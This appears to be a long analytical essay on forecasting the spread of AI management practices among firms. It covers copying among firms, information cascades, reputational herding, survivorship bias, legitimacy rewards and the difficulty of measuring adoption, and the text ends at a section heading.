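# Forecasting how AI management practices spread when firms imitate each other

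## Copying among firms and the AI practices to be forecast

Firms take many of their management practices from other firms, often before anyone has shown that the practices work. Researchers in sociology, economics and management have studied this copying for more than forty years, in cases ranging from total quality management to mass layoffs. The adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) is a new case. An AI decision tool is software that uses AI to make or recommend management decisions, such as whom to hire, how to rate staff or which strategy to choose. An AI management practice is any way of running a firm that builds on AI, whether by using such tools, requiring staff to use AI, or cutting staff because of what AI does or may do. How far these practices spread will depend partly on how well they work and partly on how closely firms watch one another.

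Two retailers might buy the same tool for screening job applications for different reasons. The first runs it alongside its recruiters for six months, has both rate the same applicants, and checks how the people it hired turned out. It buys the tool because the tool did better than the recruiters. The second buys it because three competitors have it and the board wants to know why the company doesn't. Any survey of adoption will count the two purchases identically, but the retailers respond to different news. A bad trial would have stopped the first, while the second would have stopped only if its competitors had changed their minds about the tool.

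Firms have mixed motives for adopting AI. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. Many felt they had little choice because their superiors wanted AI in the business, they feared falling behind competitors, and applicants were using AI to send out polished applications in bulk. One chief executive described a colleague pressing for a company ChatGPT account because "we need it", and added, "I have to ask, do you?" Most of the gains the recruiters reported were marginal. The researchers sought out people who already used generative AI, so the interviews can't show how common each motive is among firms at large. Some of these motives also don't involve copying. A recruiter who buys a filter because applications have doubled is reacting to a heavier workload, and would buy it even if no competitor had.

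### Three pressures towards sameness

The standard account of why organisations grow alike is *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell. They argued that people who rationally try to change their organisations end up making them more similar, and they named three processes that produce this result.

Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on or must obey. If a state requires employers to audit hiring software for bias, employers there will end up with similar audits. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Personnel managers who took the same courses and go to the same conferences bring the same idea of good practice to the firms that employ them. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. An organisation that can't tell what will work models itself on others, as the second retailer did. Mimetic isomorphism is the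 tendency of organisations facing uncertainty to become alike by copying one another. Even if the practice does nothing for its output, the copying firm gains legitimacy, the judgement of investors, peers and the public that it operates as a firm should.

All three pressures can act on AI at once. Reis and Pinheiro Junior (2025) match them to regulatory compliance, industry benchmarks and competitive imitation, but their essay is theoretical and has no data on which pressure is strongest.

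Mimetic copying will probably matter here. DiMaggio and Powell predicted it where goals are ambiguous and technology is uncertain, and both are true of a hiring tool. Managers disagree about what a good hire is. They need a year or more to find out whether they made one, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model inside the tool. They never learn how the rejected applicants would have done. A careful trial is expensive and may settle little, while finding out what competitors use takes a phone call. Tingling and Parent argue that mimicry can override a firm's own evaluation when the firm selects technology.

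Some commentators consider it settled that firms took up generative AI because everyone else was doing so. *The Copycat Economy*, an essay in the newsletter Untangled, makes this claim and cites poor returns as evidence. Poor returns don't establish imitation, because a firm that tested a tool honestly, bought it and then failed to fit it into its work would have them too.

### Fads, and copying that makes sense

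A management fad is a practice that spreads quickly through imitation and that many of its adopters later drop. A practice that spreads quickly and stays is not a fad, even if firms had weak reasons for adopting it, so nobody can be sure that a practice is a fad while it is still spreading. Contemporary opinion is a poor guide to whether a practice is a fad. Staw and Epstein (2000) observed that practitioners and researchers tend to agree that older techniques never deserved their popularity, but write much more warmly about current ones, which at that time included total quality management, teams and empowerment.

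Imitation is a better way to make decisions than its reputation suggests. Nikolaeva, in *Interorganizational Imitation Heuristics Arising from Cognitive Frames*, treats it as a mental shortcut for complex strategic decisions. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) simulates firms going digital, using rules of behaviour from psychological research by Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-authors. They found that when the future is uncertain, "imitate the successful" and "imitate the majority" can outperform strategies that need far more information.

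How well copying works depends on what the firm copies. Haunschild and Miner, in *Modes of interorganizational imitation* (1997), distinguished between copying what is common, copying firms with certain features, and copying what seems to have worked for others. Managers combine these approaches. Strang and Still (2004), in *In search of the Èlite*, found that corporate benchmarking teams, which look for better methods elsewhere, drew heavily on success stories but also paid close attention to prestigious firms. A prestigious firm may owe its success to something other than the practice others copy.

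The second retailer cannot tell whether its three competitors each ran a proper trial or merely copied each other. If each ran a trial, copying them gives the retailer the benefit of three trials for free, and its decision is arguably better than that of the retailer that paid for one. If they copied each other, the retailer gets no information from their choices and has joined what economists call an information cascade, a run of choices in which each decision-maker follows the earlier ones and ignores private evidence.

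When a firm copies a practice, we learn something about the firm's decision but very little about the practice. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, made the general point that processes that spread efficient innovations may coexist with processes that spread inefficient ones. A forecast has to treat whether a practice will spread and whether it works as separate questions, because the answers may differ.

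### Tools, orders and job cuts

The three kinds of AI management practice differ in what they cost, who can see them and how easily a firm can go back.

Decision tools are usually cheap to start using, since a firm can subscribe for a few recruiters and cancel at renewal. Outsiders seldom see these tools. But they cost more than the subscription fee, and they can become hard to give up. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that her firm now trains every new hire to use its system, and a junior recruiter said she was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she lost access. By its third year, a tool may be hard to cancel because the staff can no longer do the work without it.

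Ordering staff to use AI costs a firm almost nothing. Employees see the order at once, and outsiders see it if the chief executive publishes it. A firm can abandon the order without telling anyone, by no longer checking whether staff comply, so the end of this practice is harder to date than the end of any other.

Job cuts are expensive, public and slow to undo. The firm pays severance, loses what the departing staff knew, and must recruit again if it was wrong. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), Oracle cut about 30,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026, Amazon 16,000, Dell 11,000, Block 4,000 and Meta over 2,000, and almost all of them gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason. These reasons are self-reported, and a firm can cite AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or for cuts that anticipate savings no tool has yet delivered. Job cuts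 attributed to AI can therefore spread even when they don't result from any actual use of AI.

These differences affect imitation because firms can copy only what they can see. Based on visibility alone, job cuts should spread by imitation more readily than a screening tool that no outsider knows about, although the cost of job cuts would work against this. Tools also spread through vendors, who tell each prospect which competitors have already signed.

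### Announcing, buying, using, depending

"Adoption" can mean that a firm has announced a practice, bought it, begun to use it or come to depend on it. Firms often stop partway through these stages. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) distinguishes adoption by an organisation, which chooses to procure and deploy a tool, from adoption by a decision-maker, who chooses to consult it consistently. It defines reliance as the rate at which decision-makers replace their own initial decision with the AI's output. In *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) review 197 articles and conclude that acquiring a system does not guarantee that anyone uses it much.

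The early stages are much easier to observe. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) dates a public company's adoption from its first OpenAI Enterprise account, which records only a purchase from one supplier. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a business as an adopter if it spent anything on an AI product in the period. Dependence is the hardest stage to observe, and even the people involved may misjudge it. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed insisted that they made the final decisions, but generative AI was writing the job requirements, interview rubrics and candidate summaries on which they based those decisions. If a survey had asked them whether AI makes hiring decisions, they would have answered no in good faith.

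Yu and colleagues tried to measure how deeply American companies use AI from the annual reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which the law forbids materially misleading statements. A language model scored each firm's passages on AI from 1, for no sign of current adoption, to 5, for AI embedded across the business. For 2025, 18% of S&P 500 firms scored 1, 10% scored 4, for production use with expected financial results, and 11% scored 5. The adoption rate is therefore 82% if exploring AI counts, 21% if only production use counts, and 11% if only deep integration counts. Across industries, the scores correlate well with other sources (0.76 with Census data and 0.87 with Ramp's for 2025), which supports the ranking of industries more than the exact score of any firm. FedEx, for example, got a 4 for 2024 based on a passage that partly described technologies it was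 still testing.

Surveys have the same problem in a less obvious form. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A firm that used AI only to write advertisements should have answered no. The European Union's survey gives firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any business purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) found that the European any-purpose rate is on average five times the rate for production alone. When the Census Bureau changed its wording in November 2025 to "any of its business functions", the American rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, though very little had changed inside the firms. The new wording may still miss a good deal of AI use. Based on the European pattern, the paper projects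 an American any-purpose rate of 34% for early 2025, and it suggests that a list of named technologies may bring out uses that one general question does not.

The gap widens again when the respondents are executives. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18% for the end of 2025 with 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Atlanta Fed runs among senior leaders. The 78% is weighted by employment, so it approximates the share of the labour force working at firms with AI. Weighting raises the figure because large firms use AI more, and firms with 250 or more employees have 56% of the jobs despite being 0.9% of American firms. Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are probably the largest cause of the gap. But Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, also weighted the Census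 data by employment and got 32%. On those figures, weighting explains about 14 points of the 60-point gap.

| Measure of adoption | Unit | Date | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | US firms | October 2025 | about 10% | St. Louis Fed |
| AI in any business function, past two weeks | US firms | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| AI in at least one business function | US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
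| Generative AI at work | US workers | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| AI use according to executives | US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Production use or deeper, from annual reports | S&P 500 firms | 2025 | 21% | Yu and colleagues |

Much of the rest must come from the wording and from who answers. Allen cautiously suggests another possible cause, that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. If so, the pressure to imitate inflates the figures that a forecaster would use to detect that pressure.

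In all of these rates, a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets software rank its job applicants, so none of them measures the adoption of AI management practices. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that researchers should count individual applications, each a combination of a technology, a business function and a purpose, and reports that only four of the 44 firm-level studies he reviewed recorded what the AI was for. Even a narrow label can cover different practices, because firms adapt practices as they adopt them (Ansari, Fiss and Zajac, 2010). A usable forecast would predict a quantity such as the share of American firms with over 250 employees whose recruiters use AI to rank applicants for most vacancies.

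### What there is to forecast

After choosing a practice and a stage, a forecaster has four questions left to answer. The first is how fast the practice will spread, meaning what share of which firms will have reached that stage by what date. The broad Census measure has moved slowly since the rewording. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The chart in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows that in August it ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest.

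Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions, so the number of adopters can rise with very little change in how firms do their work.

Abrahamson has proposed studying hundreds of management techniques together, so that managers could estimate the odds that a new one will be a short-lived fashion or a long-lived institution. How long an AI practice lasts will probably differ between a subscription, an order and a round of layoffs.

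Another question is how much harm a copied practice will do to the firms themselves and to the people they hire, rate and dismiss. A practice that spreads faster does not necessarily do more harm. If half of all firms buy a useless tool and cancel it within a year, they waste some money, but job cuts that far fewer firms copy from one another can do lasting damage. The corporate downsizing wave of the 1980s and 1990s is a precedent mainly for this question of harm.

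## Why a practice can spread before it is shown to work

Researchers have described four mechanisms that can spread a practice through an industry even when there is little evidence that it works. Firms treat each other's decisions as evidence, managers protect their reputations, failures go unreported, and outsiders reward firms that look modern. Each mechanism responds to a different kind of news, so a forecaster needs to know which one is spreading a given practice.

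### Decisions as evidence

The standard model of an information cascade comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Applied to firms, the model assumes that a practice either works or doesn't, and that the two are equally likely at the start. Firms decide one at a time whether to adopt it. Each has private evidence, perhaps from a small trial, that is right with probability *p*, which is above one half. Each also sees what every earlier firm decided, but not what evidence it had. A firm adopts the practice if it seems more likely to work than not, rejects it if it seems less likely, and flips a coin if the odds are even.

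If a practice does not work and each trial has a probability *p* = 0.6 of giving the correct result, the first firm wrongly adopts the practice 40% of the time because it has only its own trial to go on. The second firm can infer the first trial's result from that decision. It makes the same choice if its own trial agrees, and flips a coin if the two trials conflict, since they cancel out. Both firms therefore adopt the useless practice 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7), both reject it 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8), and they split 24% of the time.

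Suppose the first two firms both adopt the practice. The third firm knows that the first firm's trial went well and that the second firm's probably did. Together these outweigh one bad trial, so the third firm adopts even if its own trial goes badly. The fourth firm learns nothing new from that decision, so it and every later firm adopt for the same reason, forming a herd. Two rejections likewise start a herd of rejections. If the first two firms split, their evidence cancels out and the third firm decides as if it were the first.

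The probability that a herd has begun after two firms have decided is 1 − *p* + *p*², and the probability that the herd that eventually forms is wrong is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

| Chance that a firm's own evidence is right | Herd has begun after two firms | Herd has begun after four firms | Eventual herd is wrong | A firm using only its own evidence is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
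| 0.51 | 75% | 94% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 94% | 37% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 79% | 96% | 25% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 97% | 14% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 99% | 6% | 10% |

Lowering the accuracy of the evidence from 0.8 to 0.6 barely delays herding, but it raises the chance that the herd is wrong from about 14% to about 37%. Weak evidence would therefore hardly show up in the adoption figures as a slow start.

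The number of firms making the same choice is also weak evidence that the choice is right. In the 0.6 case, a thousand firms following each other are wrong 37% of the time, while a single firm that trusted its own trial would be wrong 40% of the time. If 100 of those firms had published their trials, the majority result would have been right about 98% of the time. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculated that people who see only each other's decisions get less than half of the improvement they would get from seeing the evidence itself, and almost none of it when the evidence is very poor.

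The model predicts that firms will quickly agree, either to adopt a practice or to reject it. The 37% is the chance that a useless practice spreads through the industry, and also the chance that a useful one fails to spread. Iowa farmers took nine years on average to plant hybrid corn after they first heard of it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the farmers may have been copying each other's rejection. Research on innovation has tended to overlook such cases. Abrahamson complained that most of it assumed innovations benefit the firms that adopt them, which made it hard to ask why firms reject efficient ones. Herds among firms may still lean towards adoption, because a firm that buys a tool may announce it, while a firm that declines one hardly ever does. A manager who doesn't allow for these unannounced refusals will see a run of adoptions when firms were actually split.

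In the model, firms also decide in a fixed order. If they can choose when to move, each has a reason to wait and learn from the others, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 review that this can cause too much delay. Weak evidence could then slow adoption, at least until one firm moves. The firm with the best information loses least by going first, and once it has moved, the others may all follow at once. In the model, if the first firm's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, every later firm defers to it, so all their decisions depend on a single trial. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority to guard against something like this.

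How much firms can learn from each other also depends on how many options they have. A firm that can choose how many licences to buy reveals more about its evidence than one that can only buy or refuse a tool, provided others can see the number. In the 2021 review, decision-makers could pick a point on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of answering yes or no. When their evidence was right 70% of the time, increasing the number of options from three to five cut the typical error of the final choice from 0.5 to less than 0.2. When their evidence was right 51% of the time, increasing the number from three to 49 made no difference.

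### Why these herds break easily

A cascade rests on the evidence of at most two firms, however many have joined it, and a newcomer who understands the situation knows this. Suppose somebody publishes an unfavourable study that is slightly less reliable than a single firm's trial. A firm whose own trial also went badly now has two pieces of bad news to weigh against two adoptions, the second of which may have been a coin flip, so it rejects the practice. A firm whose trial went well still adopts. Because decisions once again depend on firms' own trials, later firms can learn from them, and the next cascade may lead firms to reject the practice.

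Each new adopter makes a practice harder to dislodge if firms conform because others punish those that don't, or because the practice becomes more useful as more firms take it up. In a cascade, later adopters don't have this effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of 84 growers in a New Mexico village who were introduced to a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. None used it in 1945 and 60% did in 1947, but in 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. A forecast that extrapolated the growth from 1945 to 1947 would have greatly overestimated use in 1949.

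Even occasional public evidence helps a lot once a herd is under way. If private evidence is right 75% of the time and there are no public findings, 81% of herds are right at the thousandth decision. An average of one public finding per thousand decisions raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. Weak public evidence that arrives early is more dangerous, because it can start a herd before any private evidence has been revealed. Early medical reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol started a fad, a new study ended it, and a later study found that oat bran was moderately effective.

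The mere possibility that a practice's value has changed can end a herd. Suppose that after 100 decisions there is a 10% chance that the value is redrawn at random. The chance that it has actually changed is only 5%, because half the time the new value is the same as the old one. The next firm can no longer rely on the earlier decisions, so it goes back to its own evidence. The herd then reverses more than 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the value changes. This situation fits AI decision tools better than most practices, because vendors can replace the underlying models.

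A mistaken herd may last a long time even if, as critics of the model usually object, some firms have very good evidence and would not follow the crowd. According to the 2021 review, a wrong herd can't last forever if decision-makers occasionally get arbitrarily strong evidence, but correcting it may take so long that nobody could tell it from a permanent one. And if gathering evidence takes even a little money or effort, people eventually stop gathering it. A firm that can see what 50 competitors did has little reason to pay for a trial of its own.

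### Failing in company

In the cascade model, all firms want to make the right decision, but managers may care more about looking competent. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) used a model to show that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market can rationally copy others' investments and ignore substantive information of their own. Society as a whole loses when they do this.

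In the model, some managers are smart and some are dumb, and nobody knows which, including the managers. A smart manager's evidence has some bearing on whether the investment will pay off, while a dumb manager's is pure noise. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and the labour market judges both by their choices and the investment's outcome.

Suppose the first manager has bought a tool for screening job applicants and the second manager's own trial of it went badly. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they all see "a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*), while dumb managers make unrelated ones. If both managers buy the tool and it fails, they may be two smart people who had the same bad luck. If they disagree, the market suspects that at least one of them is dumb. Buying the tool therefore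 lets the second manager share the blame if it fails.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000), a comment on the original paper, showed that managers herd even without this assumption. The assumption is needed only in a special case of the original model. In the symmetric version, that case is an investment that starts out exactly as likely to succeed as to fail. At any other odds, a manager who wants to look smart has a simpler reason to herd. She wants her choice to match the outcome, so she bets on the more likely one.

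A hypothetical example shows how this can hurt the firm. Everyone starts out believing that a practice has a 55% chance of working. It earns $1 million if it works and loses $1.5 million if it doesn't. The first manager's trial goes well and he adopts the practice. The second manager's trial goes badly, which cancels out the first manager's good result and brings the chance back to 55%. The firm would then lose $125,000 on average by adopting, so its owners would want her to refuse. But the practice is still more likely to work than to fail, so adopting is more likely to make her look right.

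Managers are more likely to imitate each other when their own evidence is weak. In the symmetric version of the model, a manager acts on her own evidence only while the general opinion of the practice is close enough to even odds. If managers' evidence is right 80% of the time on average, she uses hers as long as others put the chance of success between 20% and 80%. If it is right 60% of the time, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%. Outside the range, she goes along with what most people already believe, so she adopts a practice that everyone is excited about, whatever her own evidence suggests.

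Concern for reputation doesn't always increase herding. Ottaviani and Sørensen found cases in which a manager who cared about profit would ignore her own evidence and follow the first manager, while one who cared about reputation would act on her evidence and so reveal it to everyone who came later. It is harder to say how common either case is among real managers. The model makes the extreme assumption that managers care only about reputation. Security analysts tend to make the same forecasting errors, which fits the theory, but a surprise that affected all of them at once would also produce shared errors. Any field test of copying has to distinguish it from reactions to a shared surprise.

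If managers adopt a practice to protect their reputations, a bad trial inside the firm won't do much to stop it, because they already have reasons to set such results aside. Published evidence should do more, since it changes what everyone believes and therefore which choice is safe.

### Success stories and their suppliers

Both models assume that firms see one another's decisions. Much of what managers hear about, though, is results, and mostly the good ones.

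Suppose a hundred firms adopt a practice that has no effect. Over the next two years, for unrelated reasons, 30 of them do much better than before, 30 do much worse and 40 stay about the same. Half of the firms that did better tell their story to a conference or a journalist, but only three of those that did worse do. A manager who follows the trade press hears 15 success stories and three failure stories, all of them honest, and concludes that the practice works five times out of six.

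Denrell (2003) described this problem as the undersampling of failure. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) extends his argument with a simulation of 100 firms, in which a community of observers lists the combinations of choices that recur among the ten best performers. The observers found between 80 and 82 recurring combinations among these firms, and the same procedure found 95 among ten firms picked at random. Observers therefore cannot infer whether a practice made firms successful just because leading firms share it, since any ten firms have many choices in common.

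The observers could separate useful combinations from accidental ones only by comparing firms with and without each combination across the whole population. This test removed 47% of the entries from the random list but only 17% from the real one. It didn't work within the top ten because their results were too similar. Someone who sees only winners may therefore have no way to tell which practices matter, which is a worse problem than overrating one of them.

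Evidence for a practice may be weak because its effect is small or because its results are erratic, and success stories favour practices with erratic results. If a practice reliably saves every firm 1% of its costs, few people will give talks about it. A practice that does nothing on average but has widely varying results will produce dozens of striking successes, and the adopters' managers will sincerely credit the practice. Such practices are also the hardest to assess with a small trial. Publishing failures would correct this bias, but Almirall and Tucci point out that researchers are among the few people with any incentive to do so.

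Abrahamson has compared the rise and fall of management techniques to a fashion cycle. He distinguishes a fad, which needs only firms that imitate each other, from a fashion, which also has suppliers. These suppliers are the consultants, business schools and management press that tell success stories for a living. They try to work out what managers want next and sell it to them, and they can reach firms that have had no contact with another adopter. Managers expect their methods to be up to date as well as efficient, so there is always demand for a replacement.

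Suppliers also change what firms copy. Few companies that take up lean production or Six Sigma are copying a particular firm. Almirall and Tucci observe that these companies receive an abstraction, which intermediaries have assembled from many cases and named. Much of the original context is lost in the process. Research they review found that accounts of success become exaggerated as they are retold, and that vague practices often spread well because each firm can interpret them in its own way. It also found that consultants enter and leave a field as belief in a practice rises and falls, whatever the evidence. Weak evidence therefore does little to stop a practice from spreading while belief in it is high. When belief falls, a firm may lose its advisers around the time it begins to doubt the practice, which would speed up abandonment.

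### Rewards for looking modern

In DiMaggio and Powell's account, firms gain legitimacy simply by copying other firms. For years, though, researchers had little direct evidence that firms sought legitimacy, and mostly pointed to the lack of any economic reason to adopt a practice. The few direct measurements came from banks and hospitals, which regulators and accreditation bodies can punish for not conforming. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) examined whether ordinary large companies also gain legitimacy by copying.

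They studied the 100 largest American industrial corporations in the 1995 Fortune 500 for which they could get data on reputation or executive pay. They measured each firm's link to three popular techniques (quality programmes, teams and employee empowerment) in three ways. The first measure, exposure, was the number of press articles connecting the firm with the techniques, adjusted for the firm's size. The second, focus, was the share of the firm's press coverage that those articles made up, which is harder for a publicity department to inflate. The third was whether the firm had seriously put total quality management into practice, which 36 of the 100 had. The data for this came from other researchers, one of whom, a former examiner for a national quality award, had interviewed managers to find out.

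The techniques did not visibly improve performance, which Staw and Epstein measured by combining returns on assets, equity and sales. Firms that focused heavily on the techniques in 1994 performed somewhat worse in 1995. Over periods of three to five years, neither the measures nor actual implementation predicted a change in performance.

*Fortune* magazine asks about 11,000 executives, directors and financial analysts each year to rate companies in industries they know, and a little under half reply. Firms that the press linked with the techniques did, however, get higher ratings for overall admiration, innovativeness and quality of management, even after Staw and Epstein allowed for size and financial performance. The effect on overall admiration also held when they allowed for the firm's earlier reputation. Between 1991 and 1995, firms that had implemented total quality management gained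 about 0.35 points relative to the others on a rating that averaged 6.7, which is about two-fifths of the usual spread between firms. But the techniques had no significant effect on ratings of financial soundness, use of assets or long-term investment value, which are easier to check against the accounts.

Chief executives also had higher salaries and bonuses, and larger increases in them, at firms that the press associated with the techniques. The firm's financial performance had no significant effect on salary and bonus in the main comparison. Association with the techniques did not affect long-term pay, such as share options. Staw and Epstein attribute this to the purpose of long-term pay, which is to tie executives' rewards to results. If they are right, a chief executive paid mostly in salary and bonus has more to gain from a fashionable practice than one paid mostly in shares.

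In the study, press coverage raised a firm's reputation even after accounting for actual implementation, so a firm could gain some of that benefit by appearing to have the practice. Implementation also raised reputation, independently of coverage.

This also does not prove that the techniques were useless. Staw and Epstein acknowledge that data on single plants, or on defects and customer satisfaction, might have shown benefits that company-wide returns conceal. If nearly every large firm had improved its quality, comparing them with each other would miss the gain. Staw and Epstein also could not tell whether executives adopted the techniques to get the rewards or simply received them. The sample covers very large, well-known firms. A company with 300 employees that no *Fortune* respondent has heard of presumably gains much less from looking modern, except perhaps with its own board.

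Still, the study identifies a motive for adopting a practice that evidence about performance does little to weaken. The reward came within a few years, whether or not the practice improved performance. It should last until opinion turns against the practice, so adoption would follow fashion more closely than results. The reward also depends on outsiders seeing the practice, which favours job cuts and published orders to use AI over screening tools. However, investors may not judge job cuts the way executives and analysts judged teams and empowerment.

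### When copying is efficient

Copying often makes sense for the firm that does it. Even in the cascade model, a late firm whose evidence is right 60% of the time is wrong less often if it copies earlier firms than if it relies on its own trial. But its copying hurts the firms that decide later, because they never learn what its trial showed.

Almirall and Tucci make a broader case for copying, with conditions. Each of their 100 simulated firms faces between 32 and 96 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on some of the others. A firm first improves by changing one choice at a time. When no single change helps any more, it can copy part of what the best of ten firms it observes is doing, or take a ready-made combination from a list compiled by the community of observers. A firm that does either blindly applies whatever it gets. An informed firm first works out how well each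 of several candidates would fit with its other choices, then adopts the best one only if it beats the status quo.

Blindly copying a good neighbour still beat not copying at all. When the choices depended most on each other, the gain from informed use of the list was 42% to 93% larger than the gain from blind copying, measured by the best arrangement any firm found. The percentage rose with the number of choices. Most of the benefit came from considering about eight candidates. When the choices hardly affected each other, the method made little difference. Blind adoption from the list, which is roughly what a firm does when it buys a packaged practice because it is considered best practice, was not the best method in any of the 69 settings.

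A firm that adopts the same spelling checker as a competitor without testing it probably loses nothing. It could lose more by adopting software that ranks job applicants this way, because the software's value depends on how the firm writes its advertisements, how many people apply and how recruiters use the ranking.

The simulation also showed that noisy evaluations do less harm than irrelevant ones. When the researchers gave firms' evaluations errors four times as large as the differences between the candidates, informed copying kept more than half of its advantage. When they made the evaluations unrelated to how well a candidate would fit the firm, the advantage almost disappeared, and comparing more candidates can't make up for that. Evaluations with a correlation of 0.5 with the true value recovered about half of the gain. These results suggest that a rough trial on a firm's own applicants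 is more useful than a precise benchmark that a vendor ran on someone else's.

As the share of informed firms rose, the average performance of firms that copied blindly stayed the same or fell slightly. So even if three competitors each ran a proper trial, their trials are useful to a retailer that copies them only to the extent that its business resembles theirs.

The firms in Almirall and Tucci's model have advantages that real firms lack. Evaluation is free in the main version, though adding a small charge doesn't change the result. The firms can also judge the value of a candidate practice more directly than any manager could. The model leaves out legitimacy and persuasion, so all of its firms copy to solve a problem. It shows that such copying can be efficient, especially for a firm that first checks whether the practice fits. A firm that copies to protect its managers or impress outsiders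 has much less reason to check.

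## Telling copying apart from learning and competition

Four firms may buy the same hiring tool in the same month for different reasons. One copies its neighbours, and another learns from their trials. A third fears that a rival with the tool will get to the best applicants first. The fourth knows nothing about its rivals but faces the same shortage of recruiters. These motives look alike on a chart of adoption, but firms with different motives may stop buying at different times. A forecast that mistakes one motive for another can therefore fit past adoption well and still get the turning point wrong.

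Shared circumstances are the easiest cause to overlook. *Competing in the Dark*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, notes that a new tax break or a labour shortage could lead two firms to adopt AI at the same time without any copying. Italy, for instance, has given tax credits to firms that invest in advanced technology, so an Italian factory that buys its first robot in the same year as its competitors may be responding to the same credit rather than copying them.

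Researchers who study organisations have often ignored this possibility. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021), in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, list many studies that found similar organisations doing similar things and called it imitation. One counted any two peer firms with the same auditor as a case of imitation. Another found that companies were more likely to drop the auditor Arthur Andersen, during the scandal over its client Enron, if other companies had dropped it, and attributed this to anxiety about status. But Andersen was collapsing, so its clients had to leave regardless of what other companies did. This mistake is easiest to make with firms that closely resemble each other, because theory predicts that they will copy each other most and they are also the most likely to face the same shock.

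When adoption by one group of firms predicts adoption by another, economists sometimes attribute this to outside forces acting on both groups rather than to copying. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, which covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, uses adoption rates among American firms to predict AI adoption by similar European ones. It treats the American rates as a measure of those outside forces. Data on who adopted and when fit either interpretation.

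### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in whom a firm follows and in what would change its mind.

| Why firms adopt together | Whom a firm follows | What else the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Shared shock | Nobody | Firms move together even when they can't observe each other, and news of others' adoption changes nothing |
| Learning | Firms in similar circumstances, whether or not they compete | Adoption rises after others get good results and falls after they get bad ones |
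| Answering a rival | Direct competitors | A monopolist doesn't react |
| Copying for legitimacy | The majority, or prestigious firms | A firm's own needs predict adoption poorly, and other firms' results matter little |

When a firm's own needs don't predict its adoption, it may be seeking legitimacy, or it may be in an information cascade, where it has a sound reason to set its own evidence aside. Competition can also make a practice more attractive once a rival adopts it, as when a retailer has to match a rival's faster hiring. Economists call this strategic complementarity. But a rival's adoption can also make a practice less attractive, in which case competitors will avoid it. Legitimacy is easiest to identify where social pressure discourages a practice, as it did with downsizing in Japan.

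### Early and late adopters

One long-standing test compares early and late adopters of a practice. If early adopters need the practice and late adopters take it up because everybody else has it, an organisation's needs should predict early adoption but not late adoption.

*Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1983) applied this test to American cities between 1880 and 1935, when many of them replaced political patronage with civil service rules for hiring officials. Cities adopted the reform quickly in states that required it and gradually elsewhere. A city's own characteristics, such as its share of immigrants, predicted adoption at first but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that people had by then come to expect civil service rules of a proper city government.

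In *Customization or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) also examined what form a practice took, using survey and archival data on total quality management in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tailored the programmes to their own circumstances to gain efficiency, while later adopters gained legitimacy by taking the standard version.

A firm's needs can stop predicting adoption even when no firm copies another. Suppose a screening tool costs $100,000 a year, and only the 20 firms with the most applicants, out of 100, would save that much by using it. Those 20 buy it, so the number of applicants predicts adoption perfectly. Then the price falls to $5,000, and nearly all the other firms buy the tool because it now saves them more than it costs. An analyst would find that need drove the early adopters and that the late ones seemed to copy them, although every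 firm had compared the savings with the price for itself. This mistake is especially likely with AI tools, because their prices and capabilities change so fast.

The hospital study is harder to explain without imitation, since falling costs don't account for late adopters gaining legitimacy. Still, a hospital that starts late may choose the standard version because others have already fixed its problems. A similar study of AI would check whether late adopters adjust a screening tool to their own vacancies or keep the vendor's default settings.

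### Directors who bring the habit with them

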